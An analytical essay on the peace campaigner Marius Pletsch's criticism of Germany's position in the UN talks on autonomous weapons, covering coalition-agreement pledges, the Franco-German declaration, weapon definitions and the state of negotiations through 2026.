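# Marius Pletsch's critique of Germany's position in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

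## The Geneva talks, Germany's promises and Pletsch's charge

Marius Pletsch is a German peace campaigner who has followed the United Nations talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons for the Deutsche Friedensgesellschaft – Vereinigte KriegsdienstgegnerInnen (DFG-VK), a pacifist organisation. He accuses German governments of promising at home to outlaw these weapons and then working in Geneva for something weaker. In DFG-VK's press release *Killer Roboter stoppen!* ("Stop killer robots!") of 19 March 2019, he said the government was missing its own goals and that its position could even be counterproductive.

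An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. States long disagreed on the exact definition, and real weapons are hard to classify. In *Feministische Außenpolitik in der Praxis*, Çetin and Menninger (2024) describe the Saker Scout, a drone used in Ukraine that can find and attack targets even where jamming cuts its communications. They also describe the Turkish Kargu-2, which reportedly attacked targets on its own in Libya in 2020, though its degree of autonomy there is still disputed. Many loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area until they find a target) still wait for a person to approve the attack, but their users could drop that step. One attraction of autonomy is speed, because a weapon that needs no data link and no operator's decision reacts faster in combat, as the Bundestag's technology assessment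 office (TAB) explains in *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020).

Pletsch made the case against autonomous weapons in *Verbot von Killerrobotern* ("Ban on killer robots"), an article in the October 2019 issue of the magazine of the Informationsstelle Militarisierung, an antimilitarist research group in Tübingen. He argues that nobody can foresee whether an autonomous weapon will distinguish soldiers from civilians in battle or keep an attack proportionate, as the laws of war require. He asks whether letting a machine reduce a person to data points and kill on that basis is compatible with human dignity. He also reports fears of arms races and of such weapons reaching non-state groups.

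### A convention that decides by consensus

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty adopted in 1980 and in force since 1983. Its rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols, and a state must accept at least two to become a party. The three original protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. States added a ban on blinding lasers in 1995 and rules on clearing explosive remnants of war in 2003. Hertwig (2022) counted 125 parties in July 2022. Only about eighty attend the talks on autonomous weapons, according to *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Hoffberger-Pippan, Vohs and Köhler 2022), a paper from the Berlin think tank Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik.

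Some campaigners optimistically see the laser protocol as the model for a ban on autonomous weapons. Armies gave up blinding lasers because they saw hardly any military use for them, whereas TAB found that every technologically advanced country had greater autonomy in weapons on its agenda.

The parties decide by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. They negotiated for years over a sixth protocol, on cluster munitions, but it failed because the leading military powers resisted it. Norway and others then wrote a treaty outside the CCW. The talks on autonomous weapons, which follow the same consensus rule, began in 2014 as informal meetings at which governments heard experts. In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. The GGE can make recommendations but cannot open treaty negotiations. The CCW's member states must first agree on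 a negotiating mandate, which is a decision to start negotiating a legal text instead of discussing one. They had not agreed on one when Pletsch wrote in 2019, and after their review conference of December 2021 Hertwig still reported no success in regulating new weapons.

The group began developing guiding principles in 2018, and the CCW's parties adopted them in 2019. The parties agreed that international humanitarian law applies fully to all weapon systems and that people cannot pass responsibility for the use of weapons to machines. Pletsch's complaint about Germany is based on the fact that a government can endorse and praise these principles for years without ever asking for a treaty.

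### What Pletsch saw in Geneva

Pletsch came to the subject through the peace movement. By December 2017 he had completed an internship with Informationsstelle Militarisierung and was writing regularly for its magazine, according to the author notes in *Ausdruck* (2017). In March 2019 DFG-VK joined the international Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, with Pletsch as its representative, and in August he went to Geneva for DFG-VK's first visit to the talks.

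The delegates were arguing over the GGE's annual report, often word by word. By Pletsch's account, the United States made clear that it would not support a report containing an explicit reference to human control, and the phrase was removed. Russia, which had already pushed to cut the year's meetings to seven days, wanted no more than twenty days in total over the next two years, while most delegations favoured thirty. The number was left in square brackets for the CCW's parties to settle in November. A legally binding instrument (a treaty or protocol that obliges the states joining it) still appeared in the report's summary of the discussion but not in its recommendations, which referred to clarifying aspects of a "normative and operational framework". An Austrian delegate had compared the CCW's work to putting up a tent, and Pletsch concluded that the tent had grown so large that the states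 were getting lost in it.

Pletsch found Germany's part in the talks timid. Its few substantial contributions either sought a weak consensus or focused on the technology's possible benefits, and it argued for keeping a passage that he found full of techno-optimism. Afterwards Susanne Baumann, the Foreign Office's disarmament commissioner, welcomed a "strong" result on Twitter and called for work towards a comprehensive normative framework. Pletsch calls that term an empty formula because it can mean everything or nothing.

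Pletsch was reporting from the room as a campaigner, and his judgement of Germany's tone is hard to check from outside. It is also hard to reconcile with his March press release, which told the government that it now had the chance to bring about a binding ban at the UN. By October he saw no prospect of the states agreeing even on a mandate, and his subtitle blamed a blockade by the United States and Russia. The October view fits the consensus rule much better. Germany could not have secured a treaty in the CCW on its own, so the fair version of the charge is that it did not ask for one. Pletsch could support that version, because 28 states were calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, as DFG-VK noted, and Germany had not joined them.

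### Three coalition agreements

Whether that breaks a promise depends on what the governing parties had promised. Before German parties take office together, they sign a coalition agreement, which is a political commitment but not law. On this subject the agreement has been unusually important. As late as July 2022, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues found that Germany had no national position on autonomous weapons and that the sentence in the coalition agreement was the only real indication of its policy.

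Pletsch quotes the 2013 and 2018 coalition agreements in his article for the Informationsstelle Militarisierung. *New German “Traffic Light Coalition” Ambivalent About Legally Binding Action*, a joint statement by Küchenmeister, Brakel and Pletsch (2021), quotes the 2021 agreement in English. The key term in all three agreements is the noun *Ächtung* or its verb, *ächten*, which can mean a legal ban or only international condemnation.

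| Agreement | Parties | Weapons in question | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | CDU, CSU, SPD | "fully automated" systems that take the decision to use the weapon away from people | to work for Ächtung "under international law" |
| 2018 | CDU, CSU, SPD | "autonomous" systems beyond human disposal | to reject them and seek their Ächtung "worldwide" |
| 2021 | SPD, Greens, FDP | "lethal" autonomous systems "completely removed from human control" | to reject them and push "actively" for their international Ächtung |

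The change from "fully automated" to "autonomous" matters, even if a drafter in 2018 or 2021 simply copied the term from the Geneva talks, which officially concern "lethal autonomous weapons systems". German officials treat the two words as opposites. Brigadier General Gerald Funke, whom Pletsch quotes from an interview of July 2019, said that the Bundeswehr had automated weapons, which follow pre-programmed algorithms, but no autonomous ones and no plans to introduce any. The 2013 wording covers a weapon that follows a fixed programme and fires without a human decision. Under the later wordings, a government can answer that such a weapon is merely automated. Pletsch noticed this contradiction, which leads into the dispute over Germany's definition.

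The parties also became vaguer about the human role. In 2013 they asked who decides on the use of the weapon, but by 2018 they asked whether the weapon was still at a person's disposal (*Verfügung*). This is a looser test, because someone who can switch a machine off has it at their disposal in some sense, even if they don't decide on any of its attacks.

Copying from Geneva does not explain the other two changes. The 2013 text included "under international law", but both later texts omit it. The 2021 text added "completely", so the pledge can exclude a weapon over which a person keeps even slight control. Only the word "actively" strengthens the pledge, since it commits the government to some effort.

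In December 2021, in comments for the article *A UN convention on lethal autonomous weapons systems is not in sight*, Pletsch addressed a borderline case in which a soldier orders a drone to destroy a vehicle after checking the occupants' faces. Pletsch considered this a fully automatic attack because the soldier, after giving the order, can do nothing except stop it. His reading fits the wording of the 2021 agreement, but so would a minister's reply that a weapon a soldier can call back has not been completely removed from human control.

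### Ban or condemnation

Translators also disagree about the word. Küchenmeister and colleagues render it in the 2021 pledge as "international rejection", which makes the pledge a promise to spread the government's disapproval. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues render it as "outlawing", which makes the pledge a promise to change the law.

If Ächtung means a legal ban, Pletsch's charge is strong, because Germany would have promised to seek a ban and then declined to join the states demanding one. If it means condemnation, the charge is much weaker, because a government can organise condemnation without a treaty, and the non-binding declaration that Germany pursued with France would count as an attempt to do so. Pletsch would then have to show that Germany did too little even to condemn the weapons, which is a matter of degree and much harder to prove.

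In 2013 the parties promised a *völkerrechtliche Ächtung*, one under international law, and a statement of disapproval does not meet that description. The 2018 agreement is less clear. In it, the parties wrote that they reject these weapons and want to *ächten* them worldwide. The second verb presumably adds something to the first, and in disarmament debates it usually refers to treaties; Pletsch uses it for the failed protocol on cluster munitions. But "worldwide" describes only the reach of the Ächtung, not its legal form.

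DFG-VK did not mention the difference and wrote that in 2018 the parties had reaffirmed their 2013 goal. That reading is possible but also convenient, because the German conduct that Pletsch criticises in his 2019 texts took place under the 2018 agreement, which leaves out "international law". His legal argument is strongest against the 2013 agreement, which the same parties had replaced by then.

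The government did little to clear up the ambiguity and may have found it useful. In September 2018 the foreign minister, Heiko Maas of the SPD, asked the UN General Assembly to support "our initiative" for the Ächtung of fully autonomous weapons before it was too late. Listeners could take that as a call for a ban. Pletsch points out that in Geneva Germany was then seeking a political declaration, which creates no legal obligation. He does not consider in his 2019 texts whether Maas meant the softer sense all along. Even if Maas did, he invited Pletsch's complaint by using a word that most of the audience would hear as "ban".

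He closes the October article by arguing that either the government wants what its coalition agreement promises, and must admit that the United States and Russia will not let it get there through the CCW, or it is not serious about the promise and is glad to keep talking without having to act. He mentions at least one more possibility in his own press release. Maas defended the declaration as a first step that might bring in states opposed to a legal ban, among them the United States, Britain and Israel. Pletsch feared that no further steps would follow.

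### The joint statement of November 2021

The Greens and the SPD had a chance to remove the doubt when they formed a government with the liberal FDP in 2021. Pletsch responded to the coalition agreement on 26 November, the week it came out, with Thomas Küchenmeister, spokesperson of the German Stop Killer Robots campaign, and Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of advanced technology.

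Their complaint rests on promises made during the election campaign. Kevin Kühnert, then deputy chairman of the SPD, had pledged support for a ban binding under international law, as had Katja Keul of the Greens. The Green manifesto called for binding international rules for autonomy in weapons and a binding ban on uses that violate ethical principles or international law. The agreement included none of this in clear terms. Küchenmeister and colleagues point out that it lacks the terms "legally-binding" and "meaningful human control". The latter is the campaigners' standard that a person must understand a weapon's use of force and be able to direct or stop it. The campaigners had proposed their own clause to the negotiators, without success.

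This evidence is firmer than the argument from the word Ächtung, because Kühnert's and Keul's pledges can't be read in the softer sense. But the two parties' pledges to voters were opening positions for talks with a third party, the FDP, and the three authors cite no such pledge from it. The evidence shows that the SPD and the Greens got less than they had told voters they wanted, not that the government broke its word. The SPD has the weaker excuse, because it had governed under the two earlier agreements. Küchenmeister accused it and the Christian Democrats of having refused a binding ban throughout, and said the new coalition was continuing this "irresponsible tradition".

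In his contribution to the statement, Pletsch predicted that "the diplomatic stalemate of recent years will continue" if German diplomacy proved as unambitious as the agreement's wording led him to fear. A few weeks later, as the CCW's review conference opened, he suggested that states could write a treaty outside the CCW without the big military powers, in the hope that a strong new norm would influence those powers over time.

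The critique rests on a few texts: the press release and the article of 2019, the joint statement, and the comments of December 2021. Pletsch has since risen in the movement. The author notes in Informationsstelle Militarisierung's *Ausdruck* (2025) list him as a federal spokesperson of DFG-VK and a member of the group's advisory board. He has also campaigned on other subjects, including the American medium-range missiles planned for Germany, and took legal responsibility for a leaflet against them on the Friedenskooperative's website. Elvin Çetin, from DFG-VK's staff, and Jennifer Menninger of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom wrote the policy paper on autonomous weapons that DFG-VK issued in November 2024. They judged Germany by its declared "feminist foreign policy" rather than by the coalition agreements, but found the same gap between what the government proclaimed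 and what it did about these weapons.

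## A non-binding declaration in place of a treaty

The declaration that Pletsch criticized goes back to November 2017, when Germany and France gave the GGE its first concrete proposal for dealing with autonomous weapons. According to TAB, they reasoned that such weapons did not yet exist and that states knew too little about them to regulate them comprehensively. The German government added that the CCW's parties disagreed too much to adopt an Ächtung.

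In the declaration, states would affirm that international law applies in full to autonomous weapons, that the "ultimate decisions" about lethal force belong to humans (quoted in Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2018), and that humans must keep sufficient control over lethal weapons. Governments could voluntarily compare how they check the legality of new weapons, let observers attend demonstrations of future systems, and exchange information. A committee of technical experts would brief the CCW's members on new developments. The states would later write a code of conduct with "politically binding" rules for developing and using the weapons.

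A government that breaks a politically binding rule may lose face, but it doesn't violate the law as it would by breaking a CCW protocol it had joined. The declaration would also have changed little in practice because, as TAB found, it mostly expressed the minimal consensus already in the GGE's records. Germany and France still wanted the CCW itself to adopt the declaration, so any state could veto it, which was also the main weakness of a protocol.

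Most delegations that responded called the proposal a constructive step. Pytlak's *One coin, two sides* (2018) reported from the talks that by April 2018 Belgium, Bulgaria and Luxembourg supported it, and Argentina saw a declaration as a "short-term option". In August Austria, Brazil and Chile put forward a rival plan to negotiate a treaty guaranteeing meaningful human control over the selection and attack of targets. Germany could have backed this plan but didn't. According to *Crunch Time* (2018), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, the declaration and the treaty were now the two concrete proposals on the table.

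### "Our initiative to ban"

A few weeks later, on 28 September 2018, Heiko Maas made his appeal to the UN General Assembly. In German he used the ambiguous word Ächtung. The Foreign Office's English text, *Speech by Foreign Minister Maas at the general debate* (2018), is plainer. In it, he asks states to support "our initiative to ban fully autonomous weapons" in both New York and Geneva.

Germany had no such initiative in Geneva. Its officials said afterwards that the government was not pursuing a ban for the time being but a declaration with France "as a first step", according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN head calls for a ban* (2018). The coalition agreements leave the government room to say that it only ever meant condemnation, but the translation also weakens that defence, because the government's own ministry wrote "ban" in English. One translator's choice would be weak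 evidence, but the ministry used the word again in November 2019, when it called a worldwide ban the German government's aim in the negotiations.

A better defence is that the declaration was a means of reaching a ban. Dahlmann and Dickow (2019) read the policy this way in *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study from the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik. They wrote that Maas had made clear that Germany was proceeding step by step towards a binding ban, and they expected the consensus rule to produce a compromise in any case. TAB was also fairly sympathetic. Germany had chaired the expert meetings of 2015 and 2016 and used them to look for common ground, which is natural in a forum that needs unanimity, but TAB thought this kept Germany from pressing its own position more forcefully.

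Germany also had more practical reasons for preferring a declaration. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Débat en Allemagne et en Europe sur les « robots tueurs »* describes a government trying to please everyone. The German public disliked military matters, while the government had great economic hopes for artificial intelligence and wanted a joint position with France, which would not support a full ban. If that is right, the declaration was roughly as much as France would sign. Thomas Küchenmeister, the German campaign's spokesperson, wrote in the political monthly *Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik* (2019) that German diplomats regularly said coalition agreements were irrelevant. He named none of the diplomats, so the claim is hard to assess, but it would explain how a minister and his delegation could sound so different.

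### The argument of March 2019

Pletsch's press release came out during a busy week for the campaign. On 15 March 2019 Maas told an arms control conference in Berlin that states must urgently ensure human control over lethal weapons, as a step towards banning "killer robots", as Sundiata Post reported. Activists from over a hundred groups came to the city to press the minister for more, according to Shalal (2019), a Reuters correspondent. The DFG-VK release followed on 19 March, six days before the next talks in Geneva. Its argument runs as follows:

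1. The governing parties promised an Ächtung in 2013 and again in 2018.
2. The declaration that Germany wants with France would bind nobody.
3. The supposed first step may turn out to be the last.
4. Germany has not joined the 28 states that call for a ban.
5. So Germany is missing its own goal, and its course could even be counterproductive.

Germany and France designed the declaration to be non-binding, so nobody disputes that point. The point about the 28 states is also true, but Germany could stay off the list of them and still favour a treaty. TAB's list, from November 2018, includes Austria, the Holy See, Brazil, Mexico and Pakistan, but no member of NATO. It also includes China, which wanted to prohibit only the use of these weapons and not their development or production.

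Pletsch's case would have been stronger if he had asked why Germany did not support negotiations. Twelve organisations, including DFG-VK, had raised this in an open letter to Maas on 10 March, published by Stop Killer Robots in Deutschland (2019). They pointed out that a large majority of the CCW's members wanted to start negotiating rules for autonomous weapons and that Germany did not support this either. A government can call for negotiations without accepting a total ban in advance, so Germany had less excuse for not supporting them.

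The press release doesn't explain how a weak declaration could be "counterproductive", or worse than none. Frank Sauer, an expert on autonomous weapons who attended the August 2018 talks, gave ECFR a plausible explanation. He thought the declaration was a good first step, but he feared that some countries would join it to make it the last step. They could then say they had dealt with the problem, and the pressure for a treaty would ease.

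The government's reply addresses this fear. Maas said that a declaration could bring in states that had clearly rejected a legal ban, and the press release names six: the United States, Britain, South Korea, Turkey, Israel and Australia. But the signatories of the open letter thought a declaration would probably fail to involve the United States, Russia or Israel in efforts towards an Ächtung.

They had good evidence about the United States. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 4* records that American delegates supported neither a declaration nor a treaty in November 2017, when the proposal was new, and Pytlak heard them reject both again the following April. When Maas recommended the declaration in March 2019 as a way to win over the US government, that government had already turned it down twice. Israel was no more promising, because in 2017 it thought even defining the weapons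 was premature.

Britain, by contrast, accepted in 2019 that the Franco-German proposal or a code of conduct could be a starting point for discussion, but it flatly refused a negotiating mandate. So Maas was right that a softer text could attract an opponent of a treaty. But Britain was also the kind of supporter Sauer had in mind, one that would consider a declaration but go no further.

### The guiding principles

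In October 2019 Pletsch wrote that Germany no longer seemed to be pressing for the declaration, and that this would be a good development. He was only partly right, because on 26 September foreign ministers from France, Germany and dozens of other countries had endorsed a different declaration at the UN. It supported the GGE's guiding principles and further talks in Geneva. In Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Ban Treaty Only Credible Solution* (2019), Mary Wareham, the coordinator of the international campaign, called it another step towards an inevitable treaty, though the organisation wanted France and Germany to start negotiating one.

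On 15 November the CCW's parties adopted the principles. The German government was pleased with them. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Foreign Minister Maas on agreement of guiding principles* (2019), they contained many proposals from the draft declaration that Germany and France had submitted in 2018.

The adoption of the principles is the best evidence for the German approach. The parties decide by consensus, and the United States, Britain and Israel did not block the principles, although none of them wanted a treaty. Maas spoke of "red lines" and of a big step towards a worldwide ban. But the principles do not ban any weapon. They concern matters such as human responsibility, legal reviews of new weapons, and protection against hacking and theft by terrorists. Dahlmann and Dickow had described the 2018 version more soberly as a first cautious and non-binding attempt at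 agreement. The sceptical states could accept the principles because doing so did not require them to give anything up.

### The "normative framework"

The next stage was to be a "normative and operational framework", a term Pletsch had dismissed as an empty formula. In his article for the Informationsstelle Militarisierung, he also wrote that Germany's reticence in Geneva suggested the government was aiming for nothing rather than everything.

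The drafting history supports him on the vagueness. In August 2019 the chair's draft referred to the "clarification, consideration [and development]" of aspects of the framework. PAX's *Convergence* (2019) explains that the last two words were in brackets because the states had not agreed on them. The disagreement was serious because states can clarify an existing framework, such as the present laws of war, without adding to it, but developing it implies that something is missing. Governments that wanted new rules and those that wanted none could both sign a text about "the framework".

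In November the Foreign Office explained what it meant by a framework. The parties were to draft it by their 2021 review conference, and it would comprise a final list of the guiding principles and operational guidelines on legal, military and technological questions. The proposal had some substance, but it did not include a treaty. France and Germany's *Outline for a normative and operational framework* (2021) supplied more detail. It opens with the suggestion that states reaffirm the CCW as the appropriate forum. The framework was to be adopted there, where any opponent could block it.

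The deadline passed without agreement on one. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the GGE's report for 2021 still listed both a legally binding instrument and a political declaration among the options that delegations had presented. Four years after the Franco-German proposal, the states had not decided between the two. Pletsch was unfair to suggest that Germany had no content in mind, but he was right that agreeing on the phrase would not mean agreeing on rules.

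His other complaint about the August 2019 session, that Germany defended a techno-optimistic passage in the GGE's report, is harder to assess because he does not quote the passage. A sentence repeating the GGE's 2017 agreement that its work must not hamper civilian research would be harmless enough. But the United States argued that autonomy in weapons could make attacks more precise and spare civilians, and if Germany was defending that claim, it was helping to make the case against a ban.

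### Declarations on military AI

Outside the CCW, governments have since tried non-binding texts on military AI in general at a series of summits called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted more than 50 supporting states for the 2023 document and more than 60 for the 2024 document, but only 40 for the one from the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45, including Germany.

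Those 45 include Britain, South Korea, Turkey and Australia, four of the six opponents of a ban named in Pletsch's press release, but not the other two, Israel and the United States. This seems to give some support to Maas's theory that softer texts attract more states. But the signatures don't show that these governments have moved closer to a treaty on autonomous weapons, because the text they signed is about military AI in general.

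The American absence shows how easily states can drop their support for such declarations. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the 2026 text, whereas at least one of them had supported each of the earlier documents. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) cites delegates as saying that tensions between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign. A government that loses interest can decline to sign the next declaration, whereas it would have to withdraw from a treaty.

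The non-binding texts have not displaced the demand for binding law either. Seven of the 28 states that wanted a ban in 2018, among them Austria, Chile and Pakistan, also endorsed the A Coruña text. During the CCW's review conference in November 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The figures of 28 and 98 are not quite comparable, because a binding instrument might regulate some weapons instead of banning them all, but states are clearly moving towards binding law.

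Even so, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the conference could not agree on a negotiating mandate. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks will continue until 2028 after Russia blocked formal negotiations. Pletsch's prediction has therefore been correct so far within the CCW, where nothing legally binding has followed the guiding principles. His explanation is less convincing, because the United States, Russia and Israel already thought in August 2018 that any concrete measure was premature, and they could have vetoed a mandate whatever Germany proposed.

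Germany could have changed the balance among the states that were still undecided. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and co-founder of the campaign, told Shalal in March 2019 that if Germany supported a treaty, the rest of Europe would soon follow. That was probably too hopeful, given French and British resistance, but Germany never tested his prediction by supporting one.

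## Which weapons a ban would cover: Germany's definition and the two-tier approach

Germany declared its support for a legally binding CCW protocol in 2024, as Fersen notes in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen* (2026). The significance of that support depends on which weapons the protocol would ban. A government can support a ban without giving up any weapons it wants if they all fall outside the definition, and in 2019 Pletsch accused Germany of using such a definition.

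Germany presented its definition to the GGE in April 2018, and Altmann (2019) translated it in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Thema „Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems“* for the Bundestag's subcommittee on arms control. Germany rejects autonomous weapons that are designed primarily to kill or otherwise harm people and that are designed to perceive, reason, decide, act, evaluate and learn without any human interaction or control. It also considers the ability to learn and develop self-awareness indispensable for anything to count as autonomous. The defence ministry had drafted a similar definition in 2014, without the self-awareness requirement, and told Altmann in October 2019 that the 2014 version still applied.

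The ministry contrasts autonomous weapons with "fully automatic" or highly automated ones, which work from fixed inputs, rules and outputs and do not set their own tasks or goals. The behaviour of these automated weapons is therefore predetermined and largely predictable.

### Automated or autonomous

In his October 2019 article for the Informationsstelle Militarisierung, Pletsch called the Geneva definition highly problematic. He argued that weapons with such abilities were still far off, so the definition made the problem look much less urgent. He had cited a count by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI of 381 existing systems with autonomous functions, which did not include cruise missiles. The physicist Altmann agreed, and expected that within five to ten years armies could field many weapons that select and attack targets without human control but neither learn nor have self-awareness.

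Part of this argument is out of date. The defence ministry's current AI guidelines, BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), provide for retraining military systems on new data and updating them during a mission, so a weapon that learns is no longer a remote prospect. Self-awareness is different, because the ministry also writes there that words such as "learn" and "think" are only a convenient way to describe data processing, which involves no consciousness or intention. If so, no such machine could meet the 2018 definition, unless "self-awareness" merely means that a machine monitors its own condition, which plenty of equipment already does.

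The contradiction Pletsch saw with the 2013 pledge on "fully automated" weapons is more awkward for the government than he showed, because only a year after that pledge the defence ministry drafted a definition that treated "fully automatic" weapons as unproblematic.

The ministry did have a real problem, though, because the 2013 pledge, taken literally, might have covered weapons the Bundeswehr already uses, which the parties presumably did not intend. Some of these weapons, such as the Patriot air-defence system and the weapon controls of German frigates, can select and attack targets by themselves. Frank Sauer mentions both in *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen*, and he considers machine speed indispensable for stopping incoming munitions.

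The government treats automated weapons differently because it considers their effects predictable. Brigadier General Funke argued in 2019 that the Bundeswehr's weapons therefore make no decisions about life and death. Altmann replied that this ignores how brittle complex software is and how unpredictable its surroundings are. He described two fleets of autonomous weapons watching each other at close range in a crisis. A supersonic missile covers five kilometres in about seven seconds, so each side would have to program its weapons to react fast. One fleet might mistake a reflection of the sun for a missile's exhaust flame and fire in response. Nobody could have tested the two fleets' programs together beforehand. The fleets could start a war this way even if their software did not learn, so predictable rules are a weaker safeguard than Funke suggested.

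Finally, Pletsch objected that the definition conveniently left out weapons Germany wanted to develop with its European allies. He named the next combat aircraft and the next battle tank, both of which would fight alongside unmanned systems. He was right about the effect, since a drone flying alongside a manned jet would have a human commander and would mostly attack aircraft, radars or vehicles. It would therefore fall outside the German definition however freely it chose its targets.

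However, he did not show that this was the purpose. The ministry's definition dates from 2014, three years before France and Germany announced the aircraft. The government also attached some importance to the question of control. According to Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, an independent expert panel was to ensure that the aircraft project, parts of which would have autonomous functions, did not conflict with the pledge to outlaw weapons beyond human control. The panel spent much of its time on what human control means in practice, which would have been unnecessary if the definition had settled that question.

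The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists, told the GGE in August 2018 that complex definitions of autonomy were a step in the wrong direction (ICRAC 2018). Like Altmann, the group preferred the simpler approach of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. The US Defense Department used a similar definition. So although the United States opposed a treaty, it defined these weapons far more broadly than Germany, which had promised their Ächtung.

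### A ban for some weapons and rules for the rest

Altmann conceded that a total ban based on the Red Cross definition would need explicit exceptions for short-range defences with an automatic mode. A two-tier approach makes such exceptions unnecessary, because it prohibits one class of autonomous weapons and regulates the rest.

France presented a version of the two-tier approach in 2021, with German support. Under this proposal, a lethal weapon is fully autonomous if it can select a target and start an attack without human intervention, and can also change its own strategic mission. France and Germany want to prohibit such weapons entirely. A partially autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets within a framework set by its operators, but cannot make more far-reaching decisions. States would regulate these weapons so that armies used them only in line with the law and ethical principles.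 Japan and some other countries showed interest in discussing the proposal further.

This proposal clearly improved on Germany's 2018 definition. It dropped learning and self-awareness as criteria, and it would apply some rules to many weapons that the German text had left out. It also supports Sauer's view that German governments have worked closely with France for years towards international prohibitions and obligations. But Sauer does not defend the older definition. He thinks lists of criteria such as lethality or the ability to learn were never useful, because regulators cannot apply them, and he noted that papers from the defence ministry's agencies still relied on outdated criteria.

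The Franco-German proposal is weak because it would ban so little. China, too, counts a weapon as autonomous only if it can change or expand its own mission, which made Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues doubt that China really wanted to submit to regulation. France and Germany deserve more credit because they would regulate the weapons that China leaves out, but their ban would hardly go further than a Chinese one.

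Pletsch's 2019 objection extends easily to this ban, though that is an inference he did not draw in that article. A weapon that rewrites its own strategic mission is also a remote prospect, at least as something an army would want to buy. The combat aircraft's unmanned companions would again fall outside the ban, although they would now be subject to rules.

The Red Cross would ban more weapons. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper by the Bundestag's research service, describes its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that carry an unacceptable risk of violating the laws of war. These weapons include unpredictable ones and those that target people directly. For all other autonomous weapons, a treaty would limit the types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of use.

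In 2021, the German campaign offered the coalition negotiators a clause that followed the Red Cross's position. Küchenmeister and colleagues, including Pletsch, quote it in full in their joint statement. The campaign wanted a binding ban on autonomous weapons that "operate unpredictably and can select and engage human targets", and binding instruments for weapons that select and engage targets without human control. Read literally, the ban applies only to weapons that are both unpredictable and able to attack people, so it would not cover a weapon that attacks people but operates predictably. The campaign presumably meant "or", since it cited the Red Cross, which objects to either feature on its own.

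By the end of 2021, the government and its critics both wanted a ban combined with regulation. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for such a treaty by 2026, and many countries support the approach, according to Çetin and Menninger. Germany and the campaign disagree about how narrow the ban should be, and above all about whether it should cover a weapon that searches for human targets within limits a human has set.

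### The defence ministry's guidelines

The ministry's AI guidelines took effect on 9 April 2026, but the public could not read them until August. A footnote defines lethal autonomous weapons in terms the ministry has agreed with the Foreign Office. The wording has barely changed since 2014, so a weapon must still be intended primarily for use against people alone, free of any human control and able to learn. Fersen points out that a weapon must meet all these criteria at once, and asks which existing or planned device does.

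The old definition fits poorly with what Germany has told other governments. Germany's *Working Paper* (2024), submitted to the CCW, describes autonomous weapons as among the most pressing issues in arms control, which would hardly be true if the term covered only the weapons in the footnote.

The guidelines are more up to date on human control. The ministry distinguishes control from interaction. It says people should take part in selecting and attacking targets whenever possible, but not every use of a weapon requires this. Less human involvement may be enough in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city. The ministry also lists the conditions under which Germany and France consider human control assured. People must understand the weapon and its effects, test it, check its legality and take responsibility for its use within a chain of command. They must also define its mission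 precisely, including the goal, the types of target, the duration and the area.

This is a reasonable list, and the limits on a mission resemble those the Red Cross wants for weapons it would not ban. But the Red Cross wants the limits set in a treaty, while the ministry leaves them to the people responsible for the mission. The ministry's list also does not rule out people as a type of target. Fersen objects that whoever sets such a framework decides on categories, but no longer on the individual whom the weapon finds and attacks.

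German experts disagree about the guidelines. Fersen reports that Sauer and Vanessa Vohs, of the Bundeswehr University Munich, welcomed them as up to date, while Christoph Marischka of the Informationsstelle Militarisierung found no guardrails or clear restrictions in them. In his own essay, Sauer proposed a firmer standard, under which Germany would renounce weapons that target only people, for example by their facial features, body temperature or gait. He thought autonomous anti-personnel weapons were out of the question for the Bundeswehr anyway. If he was right, the ministry could have added this renunciation to its list of conditions and given up little militarily.

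How the ministry understands control also affects what Germany would ban. The Bundesregierung's *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), an answer to questions from the AfD in parliament, distinguishes weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. The government seeks a ban only on weapons beyond human control, and international rules for those with autonomous functions. If setting a weapon's mission and meeting the ministry's other conditions counts as control, the ban would cover very few weapons that an army might buy.

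### Three weapons under each text

The GGE has since adopted a broader definition in its report of 4 September 2026 (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). The draft definition in the *Rolling text* (GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems, 2025) already covered any combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. In a United Nations transcript, a Nigerian delegate took the September version to mean intervention by the person operating the weapon.

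Shortly before the adoption, the chair put on record that the group understood the definition to depend on a weapon's capability, not its primary function or the purpose it was designed for, according to another United Nations transcript. It also matters who chooses the target. The definition apparently leaves out an attack on a specific group of targets that military personnel have picked, such as a particular formation. But if they give the weapon only a class of targets, and the weapon works out which objects in that class to attack, the definition covers it.

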